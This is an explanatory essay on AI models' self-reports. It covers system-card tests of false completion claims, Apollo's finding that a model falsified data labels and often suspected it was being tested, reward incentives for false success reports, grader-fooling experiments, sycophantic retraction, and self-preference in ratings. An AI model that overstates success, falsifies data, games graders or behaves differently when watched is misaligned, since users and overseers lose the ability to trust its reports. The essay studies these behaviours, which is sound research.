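The search test also counts more than one kind of failure. A model that invents a search claims work it didn't do. Answering from memory without mentioning the broken tool is less serious if the answer is right, but the user will still think the information is current.

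For a more realistic estimate, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' use of its software, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the results of their commands. A monitoring system flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples, but the figures cover eleven categories of misbehaviour, so the rate of false reports alone must be lower.

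The comparison may make Astra look better than it is, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor will find less misbehaviour even when Astra behaves just as badly. But misbehaviour also fell in categories that leave evidence in the commands themselves, so less revealing reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes two tests of how Anthropic's models report errors in finished work. In one, the logic behind a set of numbers is questionable, and a model fails if it notices this but reports the numbers as if nothing were wrong. Opus 4.8 never did so, and Anthropic calls it the first model with a perfect score. But a model that never noticed the problem would also get a perfect score, so the test measures only whether a model discloses the problems it notices.

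The other test catches both kinds of failure. Anthropic gives the model a prewritten record of a coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or unimplemented features. It then asks the model, in general terms, to summarise its work. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose the problems 3.7% of the time. Anthropic knows what is in the record, so an unnoticed failure counts against the model as much as a concealed one. This measure is closer to what a user needs to know, although the model hadn't done the work it was summarising. An agent that has spent three hours on a program might summarise it differently, if only because a failed test is harder to find in a much longer record.

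Anthropic emphasises a broader measure for its newer models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model has the best score so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and that the company now also tests models on impossible tasks. These tasks are good for finding false completion claims, because any report of success must be wrong. But the overall audit score combines many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the model honestly reports failure.

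It is harder to say anything about Google's models. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complains that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, described tests without giving their results. He makes the same complaint about parts of Anthropic's much longer card. Readers can't use a test to decide how far to trust a model's reports if its results aren't published.

### What outsiders have checked

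All of these rates come from the companies that built the models. Outside organisations also test new models before release, but often for something else. METR (2026) examined how much Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and states that its summary doesn't cover whether the model has particular alignment properties, which would include honesty. METR's name in the announcement therefore doesn't mean that METR confirmed Anthropic's audit.

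Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, provided the closest thing to an outside check. It had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI published the results in its system card. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

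Apollo also questioned Astra afterwards. In some cases, the model repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Further questioning therefore doesn't always reveal a model's own errors.

The difference between 0.17% and 36% is far too large to be due to chance. But Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Good behaviour when a model suspects a test doesn't establish that it would behave well otherwise. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

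Anthropic has the same difficulty with its newest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. One remedy is to check agents' reports of real work against the logs, which would at least show how often they claim to have run commands that they didn't.

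### Giving way to an objection

A user who doubts an answer often just asks whether the model is sure. If the model then apologises and changes its answer, the user may take this as an admission that the first answer was wrong. How strongly the change indicates an error depends on how often the model would also have retracted a correct answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user objects to every answer without giving a reason. The model retracts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 48 of the 80 right ones. The likelihood ratio of a retraction is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or 1.33, so a retraction raises the chance that an answer was wrong only from 20% to 25%. Even if the model replaced every wrong answer it retracted with the right one, it would end up with 48 correct answers instead of 80. Its refusals to retract are more informative, since 32 of the 36 answers it defends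 are right.

In a fair test of how models respond to objections, the researcher has to object to right and wrong answers equally often. The test also needs a comparison in which the researcher only repeats the question, because models' answers vary even without an objection. If a model abandons 10% of its right answers when the question is repeated and 60% after an objection, the objection accounts for only 50 percentage points. Some of the right answers behind the other 10 points may have been lucky guesses.

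Sometimes, though, a model is right to change its answer. A doctor who corrects it about her own patient probably has information it lacks, so it should give her objection weight. Researchers testing for unwarranted admissions of error should therefore use objections that contain no new information, or compare how the model responds to an expert's objection and to a stranger's.

Published results on whether models accept false premises or give in under pressure are less specific than those on false completion. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested the model for both. The model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Anthropic made this comparison only among its own models, and the best of them could still give in often.

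Asking a model beforehand whether it will stand by its answers doesn't help much either, since the models Binder and colleagues tested could predict this no better than another model could.

### How rewards can produce false reports

People may exaggerate their success to protect their self-esteem. An AI system could learn to exaggerate without having any, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose an agent has failed at a task, and a grader reads its report. If the agent claims success, the grader catches the false claim with probability $d$ and imposes a penalty $c$, and otherwise gives a reward of 1. An honest admission earns a smaller reward $h$, for effort. The false claim pays better on average when:

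$$(1 - d) - dc > h$$

If the grader catches 30% of false claims, imposes no penalty and gives 0.2 for an honest admission, a false claim scores 0.7 on average. For an honest admission to score higher, the developer would have to raise the penalty above about 1.67 or catch more than 80% of false claims.

This calculation is the same whether or not the agent knows that it failed. Training can strengthen an agent's habit of ending every report with "all tests pass", even when that is false. It can also discourage the agent from running the tests, because an agent that doesn't run them has no failures to report.

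OpenAI tested part of this explanation by deliberately training a model with a weak grader that it could fool. As the model learned to fool the weak grader, its answers scored higher with that grader but lower with a stronger one. The weak grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessing.

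The inflation grew during training with a grader that rewarded it, which is good evidence that rewards can produce inflated answers. Imitation of human writing may explain where the habit starts, since people's reports also tend to mention what went well, but it can't easily explain the growth.

Rewards are enough to explain the experiment's result, but the experiment doesn't rule out something like self-esteem. A man who boasts to his colleagues may still confess to a priest, and OpenAI based its method on the confessional. Models also admit errors they didn't make, which strengthens the case for rewards, because a system protecting a good opinion of itself should defend its answers when a user objects. OpenAI says its research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found that models can become too agreeable when training puts too much weight on users' preferences.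 A model trained for approval would claim success until a user objected, and then apologise.

If rewards are the cause, better grading should reduce false reports. The GPT-6 models do make fewer of them, and OpenAI lists changes to its grading among the reasons for Astra's improved alignment. But OpenAI also changed the text that Astra first learned from and other parts of the training, so it is unclear how much the grading contributed. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, varying only how likely the grader is to catch a false claim, and comparing how often each copy reports success on impossible tasks.

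## When findings about people apply to AI systems

A study of people can't establish whether a chatbot makes the same errors in judging itself, or why. A chatbot could make the same error for a different reason, or make the opposite error. Still, it is reasonable to argue, as many do, that a chatbot that praises its own work is probably overrating itself because people overrate themselves. Language models learned to write from people, and several findings about human self-estimates have also appeared in models.

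When people and AI systems make the same error, knowing that it has the same cause in both helps researchers predict what will happen in new situations, as well as in ones like those already tested. Suppose a man and a model both overestimate their quiz scores by 20 points. If both do so because they lack feedback, showing them their marks should help both. If the man wants to look clever and the model has learned that confident answers earn higher ratings, an anonymous form may correct the man's estimate without changing the model's.

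### Conditions for the inference

A finding about human error applies to a model only if the model has some counterpart to whatever causes the error in people. People fail to recognise recordings of their own voice partly because they normally hear it through the bones of the skull. Models have no counterpart to this, so the finding gives no reason to think that a model will fail to recognise its own text. The idea that people like their own voice because it sounds familiar applies better to models, because researchers can measure a counterpart to familiarity, which is how predictable a text is to the model.

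Both studies must also measure the same quantity. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human psychological tests, points out that researchers fit these tests to a particular human population, and that the scores may lose their meaning outside it. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models scored an average of 77.5% for altruism in their self-descriptions but only 65.6% in their behaviour. The paper calls the gap overconfidence, but it is an error only if the two percentages mean the same thing. Someone who ticks 6 on a seven-point scale for "I enjoy helping others" hasn't predicted that she will help in 83% of cases, and neither has a model that gives the same answer.

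To test whether a finding about people applies to a model, researchers must be able to do to the model what they did to the people. The sham lie detector works because people believe that the machine can expose them. A model that reads about such a machine may change its answer for reasons unrelated to exposure. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had a similar difficulty when they adapted Moore and Healy's work on overplacement. They had models play another person, such as an expert or a layman, and state their confidence in that role. The confidence a model states while playing an expert isn't an estimate of how well experts would do.

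The result should also hold across prompts and model versions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends checking whether a measurement survives repeated runs, reworded prompts and model updates. Self-estimates can change drastically with the prompt. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 100 short factual questions in two ways:

| How the researchers asked | Average confidence | Correct answers |
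|---|---|---|
| Answer the question and state your confidence | 87% | 31% |
| Estimate how many of these questions you can answer, without answering them | 25% | 36% |

The same model overestimated itself by 56 points with one prompt and underestimated itself by 11 with the other.

If one of these conditions fails, the human study isn't good evidence about the model. The model may still make the error, but someone has to test it to find out.

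### Copying how people describe themselves

A model can also produce what sounds like a person's self-assessment without assessing itself. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer described jotting down words, picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no way to read aloud, and Comşa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating human self-reports.

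A model can copy modesty just as easily. People often write "I may be biased" about their own work, perhaps because they fear seeming pretentious or remember overrating their last essay. A model that has learned the phrase can produce it without either reason, and can add it to a fair rating as readily as to an inflated one.

A model that imitates human text can pick up errors as well as phrases. People tend to write down answers they are fairly sure of and keep quiet about the rest, so text may sound more confident than its writers generally are. A model that learned from such text could become more overconfident than people without sharing any of their motives. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the effects of a model's original training text, its later training and chance on various cognitive biases, and traces the biases mainly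 to the original training. Researchers could use the same design to find out where inflated self-estimates come from.

Models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, including one of how often they gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the models to predict their own behaviour in different situations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24, but it was .28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The models' descriptions of themselves seem to be mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general.

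In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) think that training could make models' self-reports more informative. They want to know whether AI systems could one day tell us if they are conscious or in pain. They regard present reports as spurious, because models imitate human text and learn to give answers that human raters reward. They propose training a model on questions about itself that have known answers, such as how accurately it answers questions on some topic, and then testing it on other kinds of question. They would also train a control copy on similar questions that require no introspection. If the two copies then described themselves identically, the training would have added no evidence from introspection.

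Comşa and Shanahan doubt that this would be enough, because a model might pass such tests without anyone knowing how its reports were connected to its internal states. Researchers would then have evidence for a "mysterious" faculty. Perez and Long partly anticipate this objection, since they also want to look inside the network for states that could cause the reports.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the improvement didn't spread widely to other kinds, and the training changed the behaviour they were predicting. This is a reason not to assume that training a model to answer some questions about itself will help it answer others, though it doesn't rule out Perez and Long's broader programme.

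### Six findings compared

The table compares the main findings about people with the evidence about models.

| Finding about people | Same pattern in models? | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimation | Usually, but it depends on the prompt | Possibly in part |
| Weak discrimination | Yes, where researchers used the same questions | Not shown |
| More moderate ratings after full recognition | No, most models do the reverse | No |
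| Motivated inflation | Yes | Not shown |
| Modest reporting | Only in wording and in assigned roles | No |
| Blindness to one's own mistakes | Yes, in older models | Probably not |

Part of the explanation for why people overestimate themselves could apply to AI models. Moore and Healy argue that anyone with imperfect information about their performance should make estimates that are closer to the average than their actual results, and so overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones. This doesn't require vanity, so it could be true of a machine. Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in three models, on questions ranging from high-school to expert level, but the models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. They suspect a different mechanism, but the smaller variation alone doesn't establish one, because a person with very poor information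 about a test's difficulty would also give much the same estimate every time. The experiments in which instruction tuning and the chat format made models more overconfident are better evidence of additional causes.

On weak discrimination, the figures for people and models often measure different things. The average human correlation of .29 shows how well self-ratings separate one person from another, whereas most results for models show how well one model separates the tasks it will solve from those it won't. Cash and colleagues made a fairer comparison and found that people's and models' confidence was about equally informative.

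The causes may still differ. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that a single common factor explained most of the variation in 20 models' confidence on factual questions, which is consistent with the models having similar estimates of which questions are hard. On half of the tests, a simple program using surface features of a model's reasoning predicted success better than the median model's own repeated yes-or-no judgements. The reasoning therefore contained signs of uncertainty that were missing from the final judgement.

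One of Blandfort and Pawar's results also resembles Vazire's finding that friends judge a person's intelligence better than the person does. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (.35 against .24), but averaging cancels out some random error. In comparisons between single models, a model's answers predicted its own behaviour (.27) about as well as they predicted another model's (.25). Vazire attributed people's errors about their own intelligence to strong motives, but the models' results can be explained by how little they know that is specific to themselves.

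Huntley's subjects became more moderate in their judgements once they fully recognised their handwriting, but all ten AI judges tested by Chae and colleagues scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. Without labels, the judges scored their own selections 0.13 points lower for originality. Huntley's explanation, a fear of seeming pretentious, has no obvious counterpart in AI models. A label is also a poor substitute for recognition, because the model doesn't have to recognise anything. The result is closer to the 2020 voice experiment, in which people favoured their own voice even when they recognised it, so whether the models resemble people depends partly on which human study one chooses.

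There is stronger evidence of something like motivated inflation. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models pair the names of AI systems with good and bad words. The table shows how often GPT-4o's pairings favoured GPT over Gemini.

| What GPT-4o knew about its identity | Pairings that favoured GPT |
|---|---|
| Public website, which probably tells it that it is ChatGPT | 98% |
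| Developer access, with no identity given | 53% |
| Developer access, told that it is ChatGPT | 94% |
| Developer access, told that it is Gemini | 0.2% |

Models also favoured an invented system called Kingo when the researchers told them they were Kingo. In a more realistic task, GPT-4o gave a rating of 5.17 out of 7 to a job applicant who had praised GPT, and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it slightly preferred the applicant who had praised Gemini.

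Lehr and colleagues call this bias an "uncanny mimicry of human self-love" and say that it doesn't imply a human sense of self. They argue that role-playing doesn't explain it, because instructions to be neutral hardly reduced the bias and because models paired words like "me" with good words even without an assigned identity. Neither result rules out imitation. A model could keep playing ChatGPT despite being told to be neutral, and if people usually write favourably about themselves, a model could learn from their text to associate "me" with good words.

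Blandfort and Pawar found a similar bias in predictions. Models given only a description of the situation predicted that they would behave harmfully 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. For ability, where a high score is flattering, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. Training that rewards a model for presenting itself as safe and capable could produce the same bias, even if the model has nothing like self-esteem.

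A better test of motive would copy the experiment in which people placed themselves further above average just after getting bad feedback about their intelligence. Researchers could give a model bad feedback about itself in one conversation and about another model in a second, then compare its self-ratings on an unrelated task. Even if the self-ratings rose only after the feedback about itself, researchers would have to check whether the model had learned this response from stories about wounded pride.

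The closest evidence on modest reporting comes from Xu and colleagues, who assigned roles to models. Models stated less confidence when playing a layman than when playing an expert, although they answered about equally well. Llama 3 and Claude 3 also stated less confidence when playing a woman than when playing a man, while GPT-4o showed almost no difference. This lower confidence resembles modesty but comes from stereotypes about who should sound sure. The students who graded their essays lower before meeting an expert, by contrast, were judging their own work and expected to defend their grades. To reproduce that experiment, researchers would have to keep the model's role the same and vary only whether it is told that someone will question its grade.

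Personality questionnaires given to models can't fill this gap. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Qwen 3.5's answers could look modest, since they described it as about average in responsiveness and people rated it among the most responsive models. Llama 4 Maverick's answers described it as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it the most guarded of the nine models they judged, which doesn't look like modesty. These scores compare each model with the others, so they can't show whether models as a group are modest.

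People and AI systems are more alike in overlooking their own mistakes, at least on the surface. *Self-Correction Bench* found an average self-correction blind spot of 64.5%. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the 14 models tested were open and did not use extended reasoning, so the figure may not apply to current systems. Moving the same error from the model's output to the user's message isolates the effect of authorship better than most human studies do, since a person usually knows her own essay better than a stranger's.

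The cause looks different, though. Making the model continue with a word that typically introduces a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring 64.5% down to about 7%. A writer who misses a typing error because she sees what she expects to see probably wouldn't find it by saying "but". The models seem to have been able to correct themselves, but often didn't start to without such a word.

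*Cross-Context Review* recommends having a model review its work in a new conversation, much like the advice to put an essay away for two weeks. The two remedies may work for different reasons. Waiting makes a text less familiar to its writer. In a new conversation, the draft no longer appears as the model's own output, but its wording is just as predictable to the model as before.

### A model that doubts its own essay

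Suppose a user asks a model to write an essay and rate it. The model gives it 8 out of 10, then adds that the rating is probably inflated because people overrate themselves. The user then has to decide whether to lower the rating, and by how much.

The human studies give a user reason to check the model's rating, but they don't show how much to subtract from it. Even the accountability experiments, in which students graded their own essays, had no independent marks to show how inflated the grades were. If the model adds the same caveat to every rating, fair or inflated, the caveat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the user tell which kind of rating it is. The model may also have lowered its rating already, in which case a user who subtracts two points would be correcting it twice.

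A blind comparison would tell her more. Someone could collect 50 of the model's essays and 50 by other writers, and have people grade them all without knowing who wrote them. The model would then rate every essay in a new conversation, once without a label and once with the author named. The results might look like this:

| Essays | Average human grade | Model's rating, no label | Model's rating, author named |
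|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Other writers' | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Without labels, the model rates its own essays 0.3 points above the human graders and other people's 0.2 points above them, a difference of only 0.1. When an essay is identified as its own, the excess rises to 0.9. The user could not have learned this from the human studies or the model's apology. She should read the 8 as about 7.1, or ask for a new rating in a conversation that doesn't reveal the author.

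She might still wonder how much weight to give the human studies once she has this record. One way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its reliability:

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{a/s_a^2 + m/s_m^2}{1/s_a^2 + 1/s_m^2}$$

Here $a$ is the inflation she would guess from studies of people, $m$ is the inflation measured in this model, and $s_a$ and $s_m$ are their standard errors. Suppose she guesses 2 points from the human studies, with a standard error of 1.5 because she doesn't know whether they apply. The inflation measured from the record is 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.2. The record then gets 98% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.92 points. Even if the record covered only two essays, and so had a standard error of about 1, it would get 69% of the weight.

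The record is less useful if it comes from an older version of the model or from a different kind of essay. If an update could easily have shifted the inflation by a point in either direction, the weight of the 50-essay record would fall from 98% to about 68%. A record from school essays may be of little use for a legal brief, and the human graders may have favoured a style that this user dislikes.

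If nobody has tested the model, the analogy with people may be some of the only evidence she has, but results for other AI models are a better starting point. They are still a rough guide, because Chae and colleagues found that self-preference in unlabelled ratings differed considerably from judge to judge. She could also ask how much a capable AI assistant would typically overrate its own essay. Blandfort and Pawar found that general questions like this predicted models' behaviour at least as well as questions about the model itself, and drew less flattering answers.
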